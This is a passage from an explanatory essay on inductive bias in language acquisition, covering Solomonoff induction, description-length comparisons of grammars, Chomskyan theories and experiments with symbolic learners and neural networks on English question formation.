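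The claim that every learner has *some* bias is weak, since it holds of any learner that generalises beyond its data, but it does rule out a blank slate. A child who learned a bias from experience needed an earlier bias to do so, and this can't go back forever, so at least one bias must have been there before any learning. The argument doesn't establish what that bias favours or how strong it is. A learner that preferred the most complicated labelling of the oatmeal would be as consistent with Mitchell's argument as one that preferred the simplest. If the data fit two rules equally well, a learner that starts out favouring one of them by 2 to 1 will choose it, and so will a learner that favours it by a million to 1, although a little contrary evidence would make only the first learner switch.

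The need for a bias also doesn't imply that the bias is specific to language, because the same argument applies to learning about anything. Pereira objected that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument assumes only a mechanism developed for language could supply the constraints a learner needs. Kodner and colleagues argue that a network could learn from as little data as a child only with suitable biases built in, and they ask what such biases are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". One possible answer is a more general bias like Pereira's 16 classes, which helped a model prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The model's equation could just as well be used to predict the next note in a tune.

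## Is there a general theory of induction that a learner could follow?

Every learner needs a bias, but not necessarily a separate one for each subject. A single rule might specify what to expect of emeralds, English questions and tunes. The strongest candidate comes from the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose work Horning drew on. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior on computer programs. Before any data arrive, a sequence is more probable if short programs can produce it.

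### Weighing every program

We can write any text as a string of 0s and 1s. Now take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as if they were a program. The tosses will usually be gibberish, but they have some chance of spelling out any given program p. If p is l(p) bits long, that chance is 2^(−l(p)). The probability that the machine's output begins with the data x is therefore

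M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

(The sum leaves out any program that merely adds further bits to one already counted.) If x0 stands for x followed by a 0, the prediction for the next symbol is

P(next symbol is 0 | x) = M(x0) / M(x)

Suppose the data are a million repetitions of "10". A short program that prints "10" forever reproduces them. So does a program that prints "10" a million times and then prints only 0s, but it has to include the number and an extra instruction. If that makes it 30 bits longer, it gets about a billionth of the first program's weight, so a learner who weights programs this way predicts that the pattern will continue. A hypothesis that allows everything gets little weight, even if it seems simple. A program that copies its input to its output can produce any data, but the input must contain the data in full, so the program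 and its input together are very long.

Once someone has chosen the machine, this is a theory of induction in the full sense, because it specifies how strongly to expect each continuation of any finite data. The abstract of the 1964 paper admits that it contains few rigorous results. Solomonoff proved the main one in 1978. Suppose the data come from a process μ that a computer could simulate with the help of random bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that does so. Let s_n be the expected squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the n-th symbol being 0. Then

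s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

The sum on the left has infinitely many terms, but the total is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

The main step in the proof is short. One way for the machine to produce x is to read the K(μ) bits that make it simulate μ, and then to read random bits that make the simulation produce x. It follows that

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

However long the data become, M assigns them at least this fixed fraction of their true probability. Bad predictions lower M's probability relative to the true one, but by at most K(μ) bits in total, which limits the total error. For a process with a program of 10,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 3,466. Predictions should therefore be off by more than 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01) on at most about 347,000 symbols in expectation. The bound does not specify when those errors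 occur.

### Learning a language from examples

In *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), Chater and Vitányi applied this to children. They assumed that what a child hears comes from some computable process mixed with chance, an assumption that covers every grammatical formalism linguists now use. Under this assumption, a learner that predicts with M eventually predicts speech almost perfectly, and can continue a conversation in a way that is very probably indistinguishable from what it has heard. Horning's learner needed sentences drawn independently of one another, but here each sentence can depend on everything before it.

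The result also covers overgeneralisation, the problem that seemed hardest for a learner with only positive evidence. Before each word, the learner gives some probability to continuations that the grammar forbids. Assuming that speakers never make mistakes, Chater and Vitányi proved that the expected sum of these probabilities over an endless stream of speech is at most K(μ)/ln 2. The learner succeeds because forbidden continuations never appear, and expecting them leaves less probability for the words that do.

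How much this means for a child depends on K(μ). If K(μ) were 100,000 bits, the total would be at most about 144,000, or 1.4 per cent of the 10 million words that a child in a quiet home hears by the age of three. But μ is the process behind everything people say, including what they choose to talk about, so its shortest program must contain much more than a grammar. If K(μ) were 10 million bits, the bound would rule out nothing, because it would exceed the number of words.

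Chater and Vitányi say that their results hold only in the limit and do not show that children can learn a language this way. They do claim that a learner that can learn the whole language from positive evidence can learn any particular construction. That is true in the long run, but the bound weights errors by how often the occasion for them arises. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument relies on cases such as questions with a relative clause in the subject. People hardly ever ask these questions, so a learner that gets them wrong adds very little to its total error.

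### Comparing two grammars

To find out how much evidence a particular construction needs, researchers use a simpler relative of Solomonoff's method. The rule of *minimum description length* is to choose the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data. For a grammar G and data D, this means minimising

L(G) + L(D | G)

where L(G) is the number of bits needed to write out the grammar and L(D | G) is the number needed to encode the data with its help. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. Solomonoff's predictor adds up all the programs that produce the data, whereas this rule keeps only the best description.

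Horning's method is the same rule in different notation, since maximizing P(G) × P(D | G) minimizes −log₂ P(G) − log₂ P(D | G). His even-*a* grammar was 8 bits longer than its rival but saved 13.3 bits on the sample. Solomonoff also had grammar learning in mind from the start. The selected bibliography *Ray Solomonoff* includes a 1960 paper on discovering the grammars of phrase-structure languages, which build sentences from nested groups of words.

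Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, used description lengths to study restrictions that children learn without being told about them. For example, English speakers say both "I gave some money to the museum" (the prepositional form) and "I gave the museum some money" (the direct form). They also say "I donated some money to the museum", but not "I donated the museum some money". The problem is to explain how a child who has never heard the last sentence learns that it is wrong rather than just rare.

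Here is a simplified version of their calculation. Suppose a child hears 100 sentences with these verbs: 80 with "give" in the direct form, 12 with "give" in the prepositional form, and 8 with "donate", all prepositional. The child compares two grammars:

- Permissive: "give" and "donate" take the direct form with probability 0.80 and the prepositional form with probability 0.20.
- Strict: "give" takes the direct form with probability 0.87 and the prepositional form with probability 0.13, and "donate" always takes the prepositional form.

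Suppose each symbol in a grammar takes 10 bits to encode and each probability takes 6.6 bits, enough for two decimal places. The permissive grammar has five symbols (two verbs, two forms and a mark for the end of the rule) and two probabilities. The strict one has seven symbols and three probabilities. For the data, the child only has to record which form each sentence takes, because everything else requires the same number of bits under both grammars. A prepositional sentence with "donate" requires −log₂ 0.20 = 2.3 bits under the permissive grammar and none under the strict one, which allows only that form with "donate".

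| Bits needed | Permissive grammar | Strict grammar |
|---|---|---|
| To write out the grammar | 63.2 | 89.8 |
| To encode 100 sentences | 72.2 | 51.4 |
| Total for 100 sentences | 135.4 | 141.2 |
| Total for 200 sentences in the same proportions | 207.6 | 192.6 |

The permissive grammar gives the shorter description until about 128 sentences, when the child has heard "donate" about ten times. After that, the strict grammar gives the shorter one. A learner that follows this rule will at first accept "I donated the museum some money" and later reject it. Hsu and Chater point out that children also overgeneralise early and then retreat.

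Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, report such estimates for 15 constructions, converted into years. They assumed that a child hears 6 million words a year and took the frequencies from 385 million words of American English, nine-tenths of it written. Some restrictions would take only a few years to learn, while the slowest, the restriction on contracting "want to" to "wanna", would take 3,800 years. English speakers can turn "Which team do you want to beat?" into "Which team do you wanna beat?", but not "Which team do you want to win?" into "Which team do you wanna win?"

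The absolute numbers are not reliable. If the child's existing grammar contains 200 symbols rather than the assumed 100,000, all the estimated times fall by about half. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a ranking, which they tested by asking 200 English speakers to rate sentences. The easier a restriction was predicted to be to learn, the more strongly people rejected violations of it, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 in two sets of sentences. The construction's frequency predicted the ratings less well (0.43 and 0.38, neither statistically significant). This support is modest because there were only fifteen constructions, and finding one correlation significant and another not doesn't establish that the first is really larger.

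The method also assumes much of what is in dispute. It compares two grammars that the researcher has written, for a child who already knows the rest of the language, so it measures whether the evidence is enough to choose between them, not whether a child would think of them. How the researcher writes the rule can also change the answer drastically. The estimate of 3,800 years is for a restriction on "want to" alone, but Hsu and Chater note that if a child treats the restriction as one instance of a more general rule, many other sentences become evidence for it. They allow that a child might also rely on tone of voice, context or innate knowledge.

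### Can a learner compute the predictions?

No computer can calculate M(x) exactly, because it would have to know which programs eventually produce x, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will. A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that produces x. The sum gets closer to M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is.

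Solomonoff insisted in a 2009 abstract, collected in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that his predictor's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Kodner and colleagues reply that the shortcuts needed to avoid the uncomputable steps make Chater and Vitányi's theorem irrelevant to real learners. The theorem covers only the exact predictor, but the argument behind it also applies to a learner with a finite list of hypotheses whose predictions it can compute. The learner gives each hypothesis h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average. If the data come from h, its total squared error is at most (ln 2 / 2) × log₂(1/w(h)). This is the same guarantee, but it holds only if h is on the list, so someone has to choose a hypothesis class and a prior. Programs that learn grammars do this explicitly, while some researchers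 have instead trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that no shortcut could avoid the restriction. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a logic that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. For any computable method of predicting the next symbol of a sequence, we can construct a sequence as follows.

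1. Run the method on the sequence so far and see which symbol it predicts.
2. Make the next symbol the other one.
3. Repeat forever.

The method is wrong every time, yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the method and outputting the opposite of each prediction. For example, a method might predict whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0, which produces another tie. The resulting sequence is 101010…, which anyone would easily recognise. A better method would learn that pattern, but a different computable sequence would defeat it.

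No computable method can learn every computable sequence, so Solomonoff's method, which can, is not computable. Such limits are easy to overlook. In 2014, Laurent Bienvenu, Benoît Monin and Alexander Shen proved that no algorithm can exactly identify every computable probability distribution from independent samples, even when the samples are flips of a biased coin. Hsu and colleagues had announced a theorem to the contrary in their 2011 paper.

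Putnam's argument rules out a universal learner that a brain or a computer could implement, but not a learner of human languages. For each method, Putnam constructs a sequence that makes it fail, whereas human languages are not designed to make children fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes the field that grew out of Putnam's and Gold's work. Researchers in that field study which methods reliably reach the truth when the possibilities are limited in a known way, rather than searching for a universal method.

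Goodman's emeralds are one of its examples. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green, or that all are grue for some critical date. A learner who conjectures "green" until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth in every case. A learner who always conjectures that the colour is about to change will never settle on "green", even if every emerald is green. This argument doesn't rely on a measure of simplicity, and speakers who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* would have to accept it. But it depends on the list of possibilities, and with some other lists the same reasoning favours *grue*.

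### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Solomonoff's prior does too. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. If A and B are two universal programming languages, and K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each, then

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

for some constant c that depends on A and B but not on x. The reason is that a programmer can turn any program in B into a program in A by putting a translator in front of it, and the same translator works for every program.

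Chater and Vitányi accept that the choice of programming language is an inductive bias, but say that it will "wash out" with enough data. This helps little when the data underdetermine the hypothesis. In a programming language that has *grue* and *bleen* as basic terms, "all emeralds are grue" can be a shorter hypothesis than "all emeralds are green". Seeing more emeralds before *t* cannot reverse that advantage, so the programming language alone determines which colour the learner expects after *t*.

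Even when the data distinguish the hypotheses, the constant can matter throughout childhood. Chater and Vitányi estimate that the common grammatical formalisms differ by hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits, which they call fairly small. Suppose the learner's language gives the any-auxiliary rule an advantage of 1,000 bits over the main-clause rule. If the any-auxiliary rule would produce the incorrect form half the time, each correct deciding question provides one bit of evidence against it. The child would need 1,000 of these questions to cancel that advantage, about twice as many as a child hears by the age of three at the rate in Nina's recordings.

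Chomsky made a related point in October 1975, in a debate with Jean Piaget at Royaumont, near Paris. In *Initial States and Steady States*, Chomsky (1980) said that a scientist from Mars would first try moving the leftmost "is", but children never do. He explained this by proposing that the notation of his own grammatical theory is innate, and that this notation makes "leftmost" complicated to express and "follows the first noun phrase" easy. He doubted any absolute notion of simplicity. In Solomonoff's terms, he was proposing that children are born with a particular programming language. Solomonoff's theory can accommodate such a language as well as one with no special terms for grammar, so it doesn't favour either side.

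### Does induction differ from one domain to another?

Chomsky's main claim at Royaumont was that there is no general theory of learning that covers both language and other domains. He used "learning theory" to mean the function that maps a person's experience to the knowledge they end up with. He expected this function to differ between language and other domains, and thought that expecting a single theory of learning was as odd as expecting a single theory of growth for all the organs of the body. He allowed that cell biology is a general theory of growth at a lower level.

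Chomsky also challenged his opponents to propose a general mechanism definite enough to test. The most sophisticated proposal he knew of was Patrick Suppes's statistical model, which could learn only systems that produce words from left to right with a finite memory, and such systems are inadequate for English. That objection does not apply to Solomonoff's theory, by then eleven years old, because its hypotheses include every computable grammar. But a child could not implement Solomonoff's theory, so it does not refute Chomsky's claim about human beings. Philosophers were already arguing about whether a better theory of induction could rescue empiricism. L. Jonathan Cohen thought it could, and Mellema (1973), in *Problems in the Philosophy of Linguistics*, defended the rationalists against him.

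Chomsky's best evidence was a set of restrictions with no obvious counterpart outside language. "We expect each other to win" is good English, but "We expect John to like each other" is not, although it could mean that each of us expects John to like the others. Chomsky said that no general principle of cognition implies this restriction. A learner that uses description lengths doesn't need such a principle, as long as the more permissive grammar would predict these sentences often enough for their absence to count as evidence against it. One can estimate whether it would, as Hsu and Chater did for "want to".

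The philosopher of science John Norton rejects universal rules for a different reason. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he argues that facts about the subject matter justify an inductive inference, and that no rule holds for all subjects. In earlier work, he compared bismuth with wax. A chemist who has measured the melting point of a few samples of bismuth can generalise to all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature. A few samples of wax do not support a similar conclusion about all wax, because waxes are mixtures that vary. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only one is good.

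A defender of Solomonoff can answer that the predictor would also treat the two cases differently once its data included enough chemistry. But it needs a prior before it has any data, and Norton's objection still applies there, since no fact about the world supports the choice of one programming language over another. Norton's own theory has to explain what supports the facts about chemistry. He answers that other inductive inferences do, and that in a mature science these form a network with no single foundation. A newborn child has no such network, so Norton's theory can't replace an account of the child's initial bias. This isn't an objection to the theory, which describes how propositions support one another and not how minds work.

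### Does the theory answer Hume?

Solomonoff's theory makes Hume's missing premise precise but does not justify it. Solomonoff's bound assumes only that the data come from a process a computer could simulate with random bits, which is a weaker premise than the Uniformity Principle. It could hold even in a world where bread starts to poison people on a certain date. The predictor would predict wrongly on that date and would later recover.

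Hume's dilemma also applies to the premise that the world is computable. We can deny the premise without contradiction, and arguing that the world has seemed computable so far relies on induction. Chater and Vitányi treat the premise as a conjecture that we may one day refute but can't verify. Even if it is true, someone deciding whether to eat today's loaf has no guarantee of being right, because a finite total of errors can include one today.

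The theorem does not justify the preference for short programs either. Its proof requires only that the true process has some weight in the sum. If certain long programs got more weight than certain short ones, a bound of the same form would still hold, with log₂(1/w(μ)) in place of K(μ). Most programs must get very little weight, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1, but the mathematics does not determine which programs should get the most.

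## What do symbolic learners assume?

A symbolic learner's hypotheses are explicit rules, such as a grammar or a short program. The researcher who builds the learner has to write down which rules it can consider and how it ranks them, so anyone can inspect its bias. Horning's learner, which has a list of grammars and a prior for each, is an early example. Because these assumptions are visible, it is also easy to suspect that the researcher has built in the answer.

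### Chomsky's evaluation measure

In 1957 Chomsky argued that a linguistic theory should provide an *evaluation procedure* for grammars. As Portelance and Jasbi (2025) explain in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, such a procedure takes the data and a set of candidate grammars and picks the best one. Chomsky thought linguists should not expect a general method for discovering the grammar behind a set of sentences.

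In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky credited children with a procedure of this kind. A child is born with a specification of what counts as a possible grammar, which is a restriction bias. Many possible grammars still fit what the child hears, so the child also has an *evaluation measure* that ranks them, which is a preference bias. Roughly, the grammar with the fewest symbols ranks highest.

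One of his examples was the English verb. Besides its tense, it can have a modal such as *will*, the perfect *have* and the progressive *be*, in any combination but always in that order. This gives eight patterns, from "sang" to "will have been singing", and listing them separately takes 20 symbols. If parentheses mark optional elements, one rule with four symbols on the right covers them all:

Aux → Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive)

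Chomsky then imagined a language whose patterns also take 20 symbols to list, but in which the elements rotate: Tense Modal Perfect Progressive, then Modal Perfect Progressive Tense, and so on. Parentheses can't shorten this list, but a special sign for rotation could. Counting symbols therefore can't rank grammars until someone has chosen a notation. Chomsky treated that choice as an empirical claim about children. He expected them to fill in the missing English patterns from scattered examples, and not to look for rotations.

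Chomsky's remarks at Royaumont about an innate notation leave it unclear whether he thought children's bias in forming questions was a restriction or a preference. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, quote his claim that the notation "does not permit the formulation of the property leftmost". That would be a restriction, because no child could consider the first-auxiliary rule. If the notation only made "leftmost" harder to express, children would have a preference against the rule but could still consider it.

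A preference for short grammars cannot be enough, because a grammar that allows any string of words is very short and fits every sentence a child could hear. Chomsky could exclude that grammar because he assumed children also get information about which strings are not sentences. With only positive evidence, a learner needs either a narrower hypothesis class or a score that penalises permissive grammars, as Horning's does.

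### Setting parameters

In 1981 Chomsky set out a theory that explains language learning almost entirely by restricting which grammars are possible. All languages share the same principles and differ only in the settings of *parameters*, which linguists often compare to switches. One switch might determine whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. Thirty two-way switches allow 2³⁰ possible grammars, or about a billion, but a child only has to set 30 switches. Ideally, a single sentence is enough to set each one, and the setting then applies to sentences the child has never heard.

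Real sentences can mislead a learner. "Apples I like" puts the object before the verb, but a child who concluded from it that English has the same word order as Japanese would be wrong. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. Subjects are optional in Italian, and if a child assumes that they are optional in English too, no ordinary sentence with a subject will refute the assumption. Legate and Yang therefore looked at sentences with an empty *there*, which a language with optional subjects doesn't need. An Italian child who starts by assuming that subjects are required can correct the mistake on hearing a sentence without one. The initial position of a switch is therefore a preference bias inside a hard restriction.

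Optimality Theory, a related theory, shows how small such a class can be. It holds that all languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, use four constraints: syllables begin with a consonant, syllables do not end with one, no sounds are inserted, and no sounds are deleted. If the ban on final consonants ranks high enough, a word like "kep" becomes "ke" when inserting a sound is worse than deleting one, and "kepa" when deleting is worse. The four constraints can be ranked in 24 ways but produce only eight different results, so a learner needs just three bits of information to identify the right one.

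Learning is easy under these theories because the learner starts with so much built in. Their weakness is that linguists have to supply the list of parameters or constraints and have never agreed on one.

### Scoring grammars on what Adam heard

Perfors and colleagues took the other approach to the problem of permissive grammars and changed how grammars are scored. They asked whether a learner that can represent sentences as nested groups, but has no initial preference for doing so, would discover that English sentences are structured this way.

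Their data came from the recordings of Adam, one of the two children in Legate and Yang's counts. They removed ungrammatical sentences and some complicated types, and replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Eagles can fly" became "noun, auxiliary, verb". This left 21,671 sentences with 2,336 different patterns. The learner compared four types of grammar:

- A memorised list contains exactly the patterns in the data.
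- A one-state grammar lets any part of speech follow any other.
- A regular grammar builds sentences from one end to the other with a fixed, finite memory.
- A context-free grammar builds phrases that can contain other phrases and appear in different places.

For a grammar G of type T and data D, the score is

P(G, T | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G | T) × P(T)

P(T) is the same for every type, so the learner starts with no preference among them. P(G | T) falls with each choice needed to write out the grammar, so longer grammars score lower. P(D | G) is low for grammars that assign probability to patterns absent from the data, so a pattern's absence counts as evidence against grammars that allow it. This trade-off between length and fit is much the same as in minimum description length. These are the scores of the best hand-written grammar of each type, as natural logarithms, where closer to zero is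 better.

| Grammar | Rules | Prior | Fit to data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Regular | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Context-free | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The lead of 101 means that the context-free grammar is more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the regular one. When a program improved the hand-written grammars by merging redundant rules, the lead grew to 311.

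The regular grammar fits the data slightly better but requires more repetition. A context-free grammar can express once that adjectives may come before a noun, while the most detailed regular grammar must express it four times, because it needs separate rules for nouns that end the phrase and for nouns before each of three kinds of continuation, such as a relative clause. With little data, the benefits of a context-free grammar don't justify its extra complexity, and the memorised list does best on the eight most common patterns.

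A context-free grammar already scores best on the first hour of recordings, made when Adam was two years and three months old. Perfors and colleagues don't conclude that a child could learn this much in an hour, because they give their learner every word's part of speech.

Adam's recordings include "Eagles that are alive can fly" but not the matching question. The context-free grammars nevertheless accept "Can eagles that are alive fly?" and reject "Are eagles that alive can fly?" Simple questions show that a noun phrase can follow the auxiliary, and statements show that a noun phrase can contain a relative clause. Counts of deciding questions leave out this kind of indirect evidence. The regular grammars reject both questions. Two of the three reject the correct one because no sentence in the data has an adjective directly followed by a bare verb, as in "alive fly".

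The result depends heavily on how the learner treats repetition. The scores above count each pattern once. When Perfors and colleagues counted all 21,671 sentences, a regular grammar beat the best context-free one by about 10,000, because fitting the most common patterns closely then mattered more than keeping the grammar short. They argue that people often repeat stock sentences like "How's it going?" from memory, so the repeats are not new evidence about the grammar. Under a model that allows for both memory and new sentences, the context-free grammar won again, by 299. The assumption about memory is reasonable, but it is part of the learner's bias, and a learner without it would draw the opposite conclusion from the same speech.

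These grammars also accept or reject strings without relating questions to statements, so they contain neither the main-clause rule nor its rivals. Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, describe a central goal of generative grammar as finding the invariant properties of languages that reflect the mind's innate contribution. Accepting the right strings is a rather weak test for that purpose. People understand "Can eagles that fly eat?" as asking whether eagles that fly can eat, not whether eagles that can fly eat. A grammar could accept the string without capturing this.

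### Searching for programs

The learner in Yang and Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* (2022) builds its own hypotheses instead of choosing among hand-written ones. Each hypothesis is a program made from about twenty operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first character of a string, inserting one string into the middle of another, tossing a weighted coin and having a program call itself. Longer programs have lower priors. The learner searches for good programs by random sampling and gives partial credit to those that get most of a string right, so that it can improve them gradually.

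One target was the set ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which every *a* needs a matching *b*, much as "if" can require a later "then". The learner found this program:

1. Write *a*.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads one time in three. On tails, run this whole program again and put the result here.
3. Write *b*.

Yang and Piantadosi tested the learner on 56 such artificial languages, using only positive evidence, and it often needed fewer than ten examples. For strings with equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in that order, it was nearly perfect after about ten examples, whereas memorising would take about 100,000 to do as well. It came close to a small English-like grammar with adjectives, prepositional phrases and embedded sentences after only a few hundred examples.

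The learner learned "any number of *a*s" more easily than "one, two or three *a*s", because the program for the infinite language is shorter. A preference for short programs can lead to a language that has no longest sentence, so children may not need a special innate instruction to end up with one.

But the learner had difficulty with strings that contain equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in any order, and it could only approximate a small grammar of English auxiliaries, which Chomsky had written compactly using parentheses. A letter in reply, *Another model not for the learning of language* (2022), called the results striking but objected to the method of evaluation and the conception of language behind the project. The objection to the evaluation has some force, because the score depends on the most probable strings, usually the top 25, and a simple model that uses only the previous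 two symbols also does well on several of the languages.

### Do the building blocks contain the answer?

A critic can say that these learners succeed because the researchers gave them the answer. Perfors and colleagues wrote the winning grammars. They accept that a learner cannot acquire a kind of grammar it cannot represent, and claim only that it needs no innate preference for that kind. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had to find its own programs, but Yang and Piantadosi chose the operations it could build them from.

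Yang and Piantadosi reply with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. "All possible books" describes the whole library in three words, while describing one typical book takes about as many words as the book contains. Specifying every program that certain operations can build can likewise take less innate information than specifying one particular universal grammar.

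This is a good answer to the complaint that a large hypothesis class builds in too much. It doesn't address the choice of operations, which matters here just as the choice of programming language matters in Solomonoff's theory. Yang and Piantadosi suggest that an operation for scrambling strings might have made the language with *a*s, *b*s and *c*s in any order easier to learn.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, provide more direct evidence that the operations matter. They ran Yang and Piantadosi's software with a different set of operations, and it learned less well. They also drew 10,000 languages at random from Yang and Piantadosi's prior and found that 94.4 per cent contained just one string. The prior alone does not favour anything much like English, so the learner must have relied heavily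 on the examples.

The operations are therefore part of the bias, but this doesn't make the bias specific to language. Joining, comparing and repeating are also useful for learning arithmetic or tunes. Putting one string in the middle of another seems more tailored to language, and Yang and Piantadosi mention that it gives a concise way to link distant parts of a sentence.

### Moving a symbolic bias into a network

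Yang and Piantadosi's learner takes between a minute and a week to learn one artificial language, so it cannot handle millions of words of real speech. McCoy and Griffiths tried to give its kind of bias to a neural network, which can. They used an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running record of what it has read. They wrote a prior that favours languages with short descriptions, drew 25,000 artificial languages from it, and did the following for each:

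1. Copy the network and train the copy on sentences from the language.
2. Measure the copy's error on other sentences from the same language.
3. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would make a smaller error.

In its basic form, the adjustment is

M_new = M − γ × ∇_M L(M′)

where M stands for the original weights, M′ for the copy's weights after training, L for the copy's error and γ for the size of the step. The procedure, called *meta-learning*, changes only the weights from which the network starts to learn. McCoy and colleagues had tried it in 2020 with the eight syllable patterns. After 100 examples of a new language, a network with meta-learned starting weights got 98.8 per cent of new words exactly right, and one with random starting weights got 6.5 per cent.

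The network needed about as few examples as the symbolic learner to learn Yang and Piantadosi's 56 languages, which McCoy and Griffiths had kept out of the meta-learning. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes to learn a language.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had said to children. They measured *perplexity*, or uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The prepared network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a tiny improvement. Preparation helped more with less data. In the preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that it lowered a small network's perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 on one thirty-second of the text. The comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language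 models support rapid language learning?* denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English, and the results for the full text give little reason to disagree.

The experiment still counts against treating "symbolic" and "neural" as opposites, because a researcher can describe a bias in terms of rules and give at least some of it to a learner that has no explicit rules. How a learner represents its hypotheses is separate from how strongly it favours some of them. Griffiths (2024) argues that Bayesian models and neural networks are complementary because they belong to different levels of analysis. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained large language models to imitate Bayesian updating, and the models acquired a general ability to reason about probabilities.

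It is less clear what McCoy and Griffiths's network received. When they left recursion out of the artificial languages, the network got worse at learning new languages that need recursion, so the content of the prior made a difference. But Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that networks prepared this way acquire useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity, and that preparation on one well-chosen language can help as much as preparation on 5,000.

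In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) object that a set of starting weights is a single hypothesis, whereas a prior gives a probability to every hypothesis. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each small sample after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network got worse at predicting new strings, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings. Brief training might act like a prior by favouring hypotheses near the starting weights, but Well and colleagues argue that this has been proved only for a much simpler kind of model, and that nothing guarantees a match with the prior McCoy and Griffiths wrote down.

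They also tested whether the network could count. In the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, a learner that has counted the *a*s can predict exactly when the string should end. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 *a*s, the network predicted the end correctly for strings with up to 38 *a*s. It was wrong for every longer string they tried, up to 1,000 *a*s. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45, while Yang and Piantadosi's program is right at every length.

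Only about one in 5 million strings in this language has more than 38 *a*s, and the network got a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. The network is a good substitute for the symbolic learner when predicting typical strings. But as with Chater and Vitányi's bound, a low average error is little help with the rare sentences at issue in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

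## What do neural language models assume?

Nobody writes down which rules a neural network can consider or how it ranks them, so researchers infer its bias from its behaviour. They train the network on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. Because the training data favour neither rule, the network's choice must come from its bias. English questions suit this method because researchers can generate thousands of simple ones that fit both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule.

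### Training networks on ambiguous questions

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained neural networks on 120,000 sentences generated from a 66-word fragment of English. Each network had to either repeat a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. Some statements had a relative clause in the subject, such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle", but in training the networks only had to repeat these, so they never saw a question with such a subject. In the test, they had to turn such statements into questions. For the walrus sentence, the main-clause rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

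All the networks were recurrent, which means that they keep a running record as they read. McCoy and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent unit, the part that updates the record: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the LSTM. They built each kind with and without *attention*, which lets the network use its record from every earlier word when it writes its output. They trained each of the six designs 100 times on each of two versions of the language, for a total of 1,200 networks.

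Even the best design got only about 13 per cent of the test questions exactly right, mostly because of errors unrelated to the two rules. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. The GRU with attention was the only design that strongly favoured the main-clause auxiliary. Most LSTMs chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, but one LSTM with attention got the first word of almost every question right. It differed from the other LSTMs with attention only in its random starting weights.

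The networks that generalised wrongly might have failed to identify the main-clause auxiliary. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify that auxiliary from a network's final encoding of the statement. The classifiers did well for the LSTMs and GRUs. These networks encoded the information that the main-clause rule requires, but generalised by the other rule.

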